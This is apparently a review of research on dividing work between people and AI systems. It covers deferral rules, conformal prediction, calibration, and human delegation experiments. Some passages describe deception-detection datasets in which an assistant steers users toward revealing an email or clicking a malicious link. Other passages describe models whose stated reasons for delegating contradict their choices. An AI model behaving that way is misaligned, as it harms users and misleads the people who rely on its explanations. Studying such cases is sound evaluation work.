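The three deception datasets contain a fifth of the items but a third of the human-only ones, and the best rule captured none of those. Of 39 ways of calculating or adjusting the AI's confidence, the best had an AUROC of 0.52 on these datasets, where 0.5 is guessing. On the least confident items across all eight datasets, the best method reached 0.81. Calibration can't fix the problem on the deception datasets, because right and wrong answers there have about the same confidence.

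Knowing which dataset an item comes from doesn't help much either. People beat the AI only on Hidden Agenda, by one item, so assigning each dataset to the better party would gain only one correct answer over using the AI for everything.

Allocating items by their content looks more promising. In Hidden Agenda, the cases that only people caught involved social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address. The cases that only the AI caught involved technical threats, such as a suspicious link presented as a learning resource. In FACTS Search, people corrected the AI on questions that a single search could answer, while the AI did better when the answer required several linked facts. But the researchers found these patterns by reading items whose results they already knew, and Hidden Agenda has only 13 discordant items, so the patterns need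 testing on new data.

Xu and colleagues also tried allocating parts of an item. GPT-5-mini divided each item it was least confident about into smaller questions, about nine on average, and passed to people those where its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined all the answers. On FACTS Search, this method got 11 of 20 test items right, compared with 6 for the AI alone and 9 for people alone. On the deception items, it got none of 17 right. In one of these, a tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link, but GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening. None of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so no allocation of the parts could have produced the right answer. Using this method for the items with the lowest confidence and the AI for all others gave 69.2% on the full test, about the same as ordinary routing.

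### How far the result applies

The participants were not specialists, although two of the datasets consist of questions written for experts. Specialists could correct more of the AI's errors and would change fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. The result also comes from only one AI, GPT-5-mini, which was a small model even by 2025 standards. A stronger model would probably leave fewer errors for the same people to correct. Much of the test material was public, so the model may have seen some of it in training.

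Participants could look things up online and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them entirely, so some of their answers may repeat an AI's mistakes, which would reduce the headroom. On GPQA Diamond, the correct answer was always the first option. Participants chose the first option 38% of the time on that dataset, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions, so their accuracy on it may be too high. One of the best rule's four extra right answers came from GPQA Diamond.

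### Choosing an expert from a set of plausible labels

Deferral has done much better in some tests of image classification. The rule of Bary and colleagues uses conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. It works as follows:

1. Run a finished classifier on 1,000 images with known labels, and measure how unusual the true label looks in the classifier's output each time.
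2. Pick a cutoff that would include the true label for a chosen share of those images, such as 95%.
3. For a new image, list every label that passes the cutoff. If the list has one label, accept the classifier's answer.
4. If the list has several, look up how accurate each expert has been at telling those particular labels apart, and send the image to the best one.

If new images resemble the ones used for calibration, the list contains the true label about as often as intended. Suppose the list for a photograph of a skin lesion is "melanoma" and "mole". One doctor is right 80% of the time overall but only 65% when choosing between these two labels. Another is right 60% of the time overall but 90% when choosing between these two, so the second doctor gets the image.

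When only one human is available, step 4 involves no choice, and the rule depends only on the classifier's uncertainty. The method's main advantage over a confidence threshold therefore comes from having several experts with different strengths.

Bary and colleagues tested the rule on everyday photographs (CIFAR10-H) and skin lesions (HAM10000), with three classifiers. These are the results for ResNet-18, the smallest improvement on the photographs and the largest on the lesions:

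| | CIFAR10-H | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the test | Real people's answers | Nine simulated experts |
| AI alone | 91.7% | 81.2% |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 80.6% |
| Conformal rule | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| Deferral rate | 49% | 39% |
| Gain over the best single party | 0.3 points | 8.4 points |
| Strongest trained rule | 99.6%, at 100% deferral | 89.2%, at 15% deferral |

The paper does not report the oracle's accuracy, but these figures still give a lower bound on the share of the headroom that the rule captured. The headroom can't be larger than the best party's error rate, which is about 1 point on CIFAR10-H and 19 points on HAM10000. The rule therefore captured at least 26% of the headroom on CIFAR10-H and at least 45% on HAM10000. The CIFAR10-H figure is uncertain because the gain of 0.3 points is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

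The trained rules sent every photograph to a person, so their 99.6% accuracy came from choosing well among people. The conformal rule was slightly less accurate but gave half of the photographs to the AI.

On the lesions, the strongest trained rule nearly matched the conformal rule while deferring far less. If each deferral counted as a loss of at least 0.02 correct answers, to account for the experts' time, the trained rule would be the better choice. Bary and colleagues attribute the trained rule's lower deferral rate to a better classifier, since the classifier had trained for another 50 rounds.

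The conformal rule needed far fewer human labels than the trained rules: 840 per expert rather than 8,000 on the lesions, and 1,500 rather than 50,000 on the photographs. The researchers estimate that the strongest competing method would need between 11,400 and 17,700 labels per expert on the photographs to beat it reliably. A new expert can also join after labelling a small sample, without retraining.

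It is unclear how well the lesion result would transfer to doctors, because the rule assumes that an expert is equally good at all images with a given label. A simulated expert can meet this assumption exactly, but a real dermatologist may recognise a typical melanoma easily and miss an unusual one. On the photographs, the test answers came from 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 images. The answers used to train the rules were simulated from those people's patterns of error, because nobody had labelled the training images in the same way.

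### Fitting a rule to a finished model

Soen and colleagues fit a deferral rule to a fixed model by comparing two reweighted versions of the same data. One gives more weight to items the model handles well, and the other to items the expert handles well. A scoring function learns to tell the two versions apart, and the system defers items that look more typical of the expert's version.

In the simplest form, where an answer is just right or wrong, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one has weight e^(−1/γ). The setting γ controls how strongly errors count. At γ = 0.5, the value in the paper's main experiments, a wrong answer has a weight of about 0.14:

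| Item | Weight for keeping it with the model | Weight for deferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 | 1 |
| Only the model right | 1 | 0.14 |
| Only the expert right | 0.14 | 1 |
| Neither right | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Items that the human and the AI both get right or both get wrong push the score equally in both directions, so its direction depends on the items that only one of them gets right. An item that neither can answer therefore does not push the function toward deferring, which corrects the main weakness of a confidence threshold.

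The "experts" in these experiments were usually larger neural networks, with no people involved. On clean data, the more elaborate rule had little advantage. For one pair of networks on the CIFAR-100 photographs, the results were:

| Rule | Accuracy at 25% deferral | Accuracy at 50% deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Random deferral | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Threshold on the smaller network's confidence | 65.1% | 68.2% |
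| Predicted difference between the two networks' results | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| Density-ratio rule | 65.2% | 68.2% |

The random-deferral figures imply that the larger network scores about 67.9% alone. The confidence threshold and the density-ratio rule both scored slightly higher while sending only half of the images to the larger network.

The differences were larger when Soen and colleagues damaged the training data. They added wrong labels, removed most examples of some categories, or made the second network a specialist by removing 80% of its examples outside certain categories. The density-ratio rule then usually came first or second. The confidence threshold did extremely badly on skin images when the second network was a specialist, because the first network's confidence doesn't indicate what the specialist has learned. The rule that predicted the difference in results sometimes beat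 the density-ratio rule, but it failed on tissue images with a specialist, possibly because it overfitted.

Both fitted rules learned from a separate set of clean, correctly labelled examples, even when the networks had trained on damaged data. An organisation with unreliable labels might not have such a set.

### Why the same kind of rule can succeed or fail

The balance between the parties accounts for part of the contrast between these results and those of Xu and colleagues. Suppose a rule defers a share f of the human-only items and a share g of the AI-only items. Then:

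net gain over the AI = f × number of human-only items − g × number of AI-only items

When the human and the AI are equally accurate, there are as many human-only items as AI-only ones, and any rule with f greater than g improves on the AI. The skin lesion study was close to this case, since the classifier and the best simulated expert were less than a point apart. The study with GPT-5-mini had 266 AI-only items and 85 human-only ones, so f had to be about 3.1 times g for a rule to match the AI's accuracy.

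The best rule there met this condition, with f at 10.6% and g at 1.9%, but it deferred so few items that it gained almost nothing. A rule that deferred three-quarters of the human-only items could defer at most 8% of the AI-only ones and still capture half of the headroom. The AI's confidence can't separate the two groups that well, since its average differs by only 0.11 between them.

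## How human-chosen allocations compare with machine-chosen ones

A person's delegation choices give only one point on the deferral graph. That point should be compared with a machine policy at the same deferral rate, because someone who keeps nearly all the work can't score far from their own accuracy, however well they choose the few items they give away.

### Placing a person on the scales

Asking people how certain they are on every item yields a whole curve instead of a single point. Suppose the human in the 100-item example sorts the items into three levels of certainty:

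| Certainty | Items | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the human right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 40 | 29 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Fairly sure | 35 | 15 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Unsure | 25 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 6 |

The team scores 60% if the human keeps every item, 69% if the AI takes the items the human is unsure about, 76% if it also takes those the human is fairly sure about, and 75% if it takes them all. A finer scale of certainty would give more points on the coverage-accuracy curve.

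Suppose this person hands over only the 25 unsure items. The team scores 69%, which is six points below the AI alone and ten below the 79% peak of the AI's own confidence ordering. The AI reaches that peak by sending the human 20% of the items, whereas this person kept 75%. At that deferral rate, the AI's ordering would score only about 67%. The person therefore chose which items to hand over slightly better than the AI would have, but lost accuracy by keeping too many.

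If the person's own answers to the handed-over items are missing, a researcher can use the average accuracy of a similar group instead, but the scores will only be approximate. The best fixed allocation also differs from person to person. Someone who is right 85% of the time does better keeping every item than giving every item to an AI that is right 77% of the time, but the reverse is true for someone less accurate than the AI. It is therefore best to calculate each person's headroom separately, then divide the average gain by the average headroom. Averaging the individual ratios would give too much weight to people with almost no headroom.

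### People and a classifier on the same photographs

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) is the final published version of the photograph experiments described at the start. Study 1 randomly assigned 449 people to three groups: 149 classified 100 photographs alone, 154 could delegate any photograph to the AI, and 146 supplied the human answers for the condition in which the AI delegated. In that condition, the AI delegated every photograph for which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of the people who worked alone.

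The paper reports the accuracies in the table below. The other three columns are calculated here from its averages, using the formulas given earlier. The discordant share is twice the oracle's accuracy minus the sum of the two parties' accuracies, or 31.1%.

| Allocation | Team accuracy | Regret | Captured share | Allocation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to people | 71.7% | 18.2 points | −41% | 41% |
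| People delegate to the AI | 74.0% | 15.9 points | −23% | 49% |
| All to the AI | 77.0% | 12.9 points | 0% | 59% |
| AI delegates to people | 87.0% | 2.9 points | 78% | 91% |
| Hindsight oracle | 89.9% | 0 points | 100% | 100% |

People who could delegate to the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. When the AI delegated to people, it achieved most of the possible improvement, and only three of the 146 pairs scored below the AI alone.

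The conversions are approximate because the people who delegated were not the people who worked alone, and nobody knows how the delegators would have classified the photographs they gave to the AI. Their 2.4-point lead over people working alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so the option to delegate may not have helped them. The table also treats the AI as a better classifier than every participant, although a quarter of the people working alone scored 81% or more.

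An allocation accuracy of 49% is about what coin-tossing would give, but higher than the 41% people would have scored by keeping every photograph. The score depends on both how many photographs people delegated and how well they chose them. Study 2 makes it possible to separate the two.

### How much people delegated, and how well they picked

In Study 2, Fügener and colleagues had 453 people rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to keep a photograph only if their certainty was 4. The software applied that rule automatically for a third group. The rule mirrors the AI's, because people's accuracy should be above the AI's average at certainty 4 and below it at lower levels.

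The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The rest are estimates that use the human accuracy and the oracle from Study 1.

| | Coverage | Team accuracy | Random choice at that rate | Oracle at that rate | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 84.8% | 19% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% | 73.5% | 89.9% | 19% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% | 73.5% | 89.9% | 25% |

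When people chose freely, they kept 87% of the photographs. Even an oracle that kept that many would score about 85%, less than the AI-led condition of Study 1. So of the 15.1 points of regret, about 5 came from keeping too many photographs and about 10 from delegating the wrong ones.

Explaining the rule more than doubled the number of photographs people delegated, but by these estimates it didn't improve their choice of which ones to delegate. The explanation raised accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not significant, and enforcing the rule raised it by 2.7 points, which was barely significant (p = 0.048). Neither group's accuracy differed significantly from that of the AI alone.

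Fügener and colleagues give no deferral rate for the AI-led condition, so people and the AI cannot be compared exactly at matched rates. But the accuracies imply that, whatever share of photographs the AI passed on, it closed at least 78% of the gap between random choice and the oracle, roughly three to four times as much as people did. People's low rate of delegation therefore explains only part of their disadvantage.

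### Did people misjudge their own ability?

Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations for people's poor choices. People might not know a good rule, might not want to delegate, or might be unable to judge which photographs they would get right. The researchers favour the third explanation. People readily followed the rule once they knew it, and they consistently delegated the photographs they felt less certain about. On this account, they chose poorly because their sense of certainty was unreliable.

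The main evidence is a comparison across photographs. For the 59 photographs that at least 70% of people could classify, average certainty rose with average accuracy, and differences in accuracy explained about 65% of the variation in certainty. For the 41 harder photographs, accuracy explained about 1% of that variation. People also delegated those 41 at about the same rate regardless of how hard each one was.

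Individual answers tell a more favourable story. These are the results for the photographs that people kept when they had free choice:

| Stated certainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (uncertain) | 43% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 (certain) | 87% |

A person's certainty was therefore quite informative about whether their own answer was correct. The two findings are compatible. If 30% of people can name an unusual dog breed, and they are the ones who feel certain, each person may judge their own ability well even though the average certainty for that photograph is not very informative. But the table leaves out the photographs people delegated, so it can't show how well they judged those.

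Even people who judge their own accuracy perfectly must also judge the AI's accuracy on each photograph to delegate well. A photograph that a person finds easy may be just as easy for the AI, and then keeping it gains nothing. Suppose that people under the enforced rule were also right on 87% of the photographs they kept. To produce a team accuracy of 77.5%, the AI must then have been right on about 59% of the photographs it received, and it would have been right on about 86% of the ones people kept. Keeping only the "certain" photographs would then have added less than one point to team accuracy. This calculation is uncertain because the researchers suspect that some people in this group overstated their certainty to avoid losing photographs to the AI. But it suggests a second possible explanation for the weak results, that people and the AI often struggled with the same images.

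Reluctance is also harder to rule out than the paper suggests. In Study 3, which the researchers ran in 2021 with 289 people and the same photographs, half of the participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after each photograph. This feedback changed almost nothing:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 53.4% | 54.4% |
| Average coverage | 12.0% | 12.4% |
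| Median coverage | 1% | 1% |

At least half of the people in each group delegated no more than one photograph in 100. By giving everything to the AI, they would have scored 77% for less work and, at five cents a photograph, earned over a dollar more than the average participant. Delegating everything doesn't require knowing which photographs are hard, so an inability to judge difficulty can't fully explain why they delegated so little. Fügener and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to careless work on the recruitment platform during the pandemic, so these participants may be a poor guide to how attentive people delegate.

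### Was the comparison fair to people?

The AI-led condition was simulated from completed records, and people may answer differently when they see only the photographs an AI found difficult. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of experiments with human participants, describes a study by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) in which an AI actually delegated to people, and their performance and satisfaction both improved. The result is therefore less likely to depend on the simulation, although the size of the gain could still differ under real delegation.

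The AI's threshold also used the measured accuracy of other people in the experiment on the same photographs. This was not much of an advantage, since the delegating group knew the AI's accuracy on those photographs. The threshold did not need to be exact, since any value from 65% to 81% gave a team accuracy above 84%, or a captured share above 54%.

A more serious concern is that the AI was on familiar ground. It had trained on ImageNet, the collection that supplied the photographs, and its confidence was accurate on average. Its scores predicted 76.9 right answers out of 100, and it got 77. In Study 4, Fügener and colleagues reduced the resolution of the photographs to make them unlike the training images:

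| | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| All to people | 48.1% |
| People delegate to the AI | 51.2% |
| All to the AI | 54% |
| AI delegates to people, best threshold | 63% |

The researchers picked the best threshold, 0.50, by trying different values on the same data, so 63% is somewhat optimistic. But delegation by the AI at every threshold below 0.95 beat either party working alone, so its lead as a delegator did not depend on careful tuning. People again delegated very little, only 7.6% of the photographs.

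These averages also combine people of different skill levels. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) used data from human participants to find how many of 20 patients an algorithm should leave to a person. For the middle skill group, dividing the patients between the person and the algorithm gave better results than either alone. For the most skilled group, leaving all 20 to the person worked best. An algorithm that divides the work the same way for everyone can therefore take cases away from the people who handle them best.

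### Language models lose much of the machine's advantage

The photograph experiments show what an AI can achieve as a delegator when its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Recent language models often lack such a signal. Shi and colleagues tested them on 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The headroom was almost the same as in the photograph study:

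| | Photographs | Safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All to people | 71.7% | 62.5% |
| All to the AI | 77.0% | 65.3% |
| Hindsight oracle | 89.9% | 78.0% |
| Headroom | 12.9 points | 12.7 points |
| Gain from machine-chosen allocation | 10.0 points | −0.3 points on average |

The safety figures for the AI and the oracle are for Claude Sonnet. The last figure is an average over 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-AI pairing, measured from the better party in each. It also favors the machine, because Shi and colleagues chose the allocation rule for each combination by its results on the test items. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, so it carried some information about their errors, but not enough to tell when a person would do better. The best rule that Xu and colleagues tested with GPT-5-mini captured less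 than 5% of the headroom.

Neither study let people decide which items to hand over, so their results don't show whether people would have delegated better than the machine. They do show that the 13-point lead of AI-led over human-led delegation in the photograph study is not constant, because it depended on one classifier's unusually useful confidence.

A language model can also decide, as a person does, whether to answer a question or pass it to someone else. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose between solving and delegating each query before they attempted it. Every model kept more queries than it could answer correctly, and some kept nearly all of them. People in the photograph studies behaved similarly, but keeping this many is not always a mistake. If a model can answer 60 of 100 queries and its partner can answer only 5 of the other 40,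 the best allocation may leave the model with as many as 95. According to the paper, a model that keeps exactly as many queries as it can solve may still keep the wrong ones.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) used a "Delegate Game", in which a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate with a known record. The models' written explanations sometimes didn't match their choices. In one set of examples, the model had answered 32 of 50 earlier questions correctly and its teammate 18. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave these figures correctly and concluded that it should answer, but in another explanation it counted its 32 right answers as wrong. Grok 3 passed questions to a teammate with a low score "as a test". These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but the examples suggest that machine delegators should be scored on their choices rather than judged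 by their stated reasons.

### Giving people better information

If people delegate badly because they know too little about themselves or the AI, more information should help. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested this with 240 people who judged whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person saw 12 profiles that gave someone's age, education, occupation and working hours. For each one, they rated from 0 to 100 how well suited they and the AI were to judge it, then chose whether to delegate.

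Afterwards, participants classified all 12 profiles, including those they had delegated, and earned a bonus for each right answer. Unlike the photograph study, this design records both the participant's and the AI's answers to every item. An evaluator could also draw a deferral curve for the participants by sorting the profiles by the difference between the two suitability ratings.

The researchers varied what people could look up. One group saw how income varied with each attribute, for example the share of people in an occupation who earned over $50,000. Another saw how accurate the AI was for each attribute. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

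| Information | Change in team accuracy | Change in profiles delegated, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Income data only | +1.7 points | −0.85 |
| AI accuracy only | +2.5 points | +0.97 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.68 |

Changes are relative to the control group. Only the 7.2-point gain, or nearly one more right answer per person, was statistically significant. Using the more accurate AI more often can't fully explain this gain. Even if the AI had been 40 points more accurate than the participants, randomly delegating another 0.68 of the 12 profiles to it would have added only 2.3 points.

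Spitzer and colleagues conclude that people with both kinds of information delegated the right profiles more often. This is plausible because one kind helps people judge the task and the other helps them judge the AI. But the income data may also have made people better at classifying the profiles they kept, which would raise team accuracy even if delegation did not improve. Allocation accuracy would separate the two effects, and it can be calculated from the study's data. Either way, the teams did not outperform the AI alone, so even the best-informed group had no positive captured share.

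As with the photographs, people consistently acted on their own judgments. With the other ratings held constant, the study's regression implies that a 10-point rise in someone's rating of the AI roughly doubled the odds of delegating a profile, and a 10-point rise in their rating of themselves cut the odds by about 60%. The quality of people's judgments therefore limited how well they delegated.

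### How beliefs about the AI change

People who use one AI for several kinds of work also have to learn where it is reliable. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people ten items in each of three tasks, in random order. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. On each item, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

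The ideal in this experiment is Bayesian updating, which tells a person how far each result should move their belief:

change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (n₀ + t)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of answers seen so far, including this one, and n₀ is the number of earlier answers that the person's initial belief counts for. Someone who starts at 50%, with an initial belief that counts for four answers, should move up by 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10 percentage points, after seeing one right answer. In the experiment, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula requires.

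People also carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points more confident they were in the AI at the end of a task, they began the next one about 3 points more confident, although the tasks were unrelated and the AI's accuracy differed between them. This matters most when someone moves to a task the AI does poorly. Each grammar item had only two possible answers, so an AI that was right 30% of the time did worse than random guessing, and people had good reason never to delegate to it.

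The effect on any single choice was probably modest. In the study's model, a 10-point rise in belief about the AI increased the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point rise in self-confidence reduced them by about 14%. Someone who ended one task with a belief 30 points higher would start the next about 9 points higher, raising a 50% chance of delegating to about 54%. These effects are much weaker than those in the income study, perhaps because people there rated each profile separately, while here they rated the AI's and their own general ability at the task.

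The script placed the AI's errors at random, so participants could not tell from an item whether the AI would get it wrong. The experiment therefore tests whether people learn how much to trust an AI at each kind of work, not whether they can pick out its errors. It also has no human answers for delegated items, so its data can't be used to calculate regret against the hindsight oracle.

### Quiz teams that delegated well

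Experienced people with a simple choice and quick feedback can do much better. In the tournaments of *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 skilled quiz players formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates per game. In the race part of the game, someone read a question aloud, with the hardest clues first, and any person or AI could interrupt to answer. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost the team five and shut it out of the question. Between questions, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so that it could answer no more race questions.

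Eight of the nine teams earned more points on average by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Those eight captured 79% of the gain available to an oracle that knew every question's outcome in advance. The ninth, a strong team, muted its AIs too aggressively and lost points they would have earned with right answers.

The 79% is close to the 78% that the AI captured in the photograph study, but the two figures have different baselines. The quiz figure measures the gain over leaving the AIs on, which may not be the best fixed policy. Suppose the oracle would gain 100 points over that baseline and a team gained 79. If muting both AIs from the first question would have gained 60, the team's captured share by the stricter definition would be 19 out of 40, or 48%. The quiz figure also depends on guesses about games that nobody played. When an AI interrupted with a wrong answer,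 we can't know whether a human teammate would have got the question right.

Only 9% of the teams' muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The teams could still capture most of the gain, probably because muting a weak AI a few questions late loses little of it.

Delegating well was easier here than in the photograph study for several reasons. The AIs' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so the differences were large enough to notice, and recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted an AI. The players were also good judges of when they knew an answer. They were wrong on 20.0% of their interruptions, compared with 29.4% for the AIs. And they did not have to decide on each question which of two similarly accurate parties would be right, a choice that people in the photograph study made badly.
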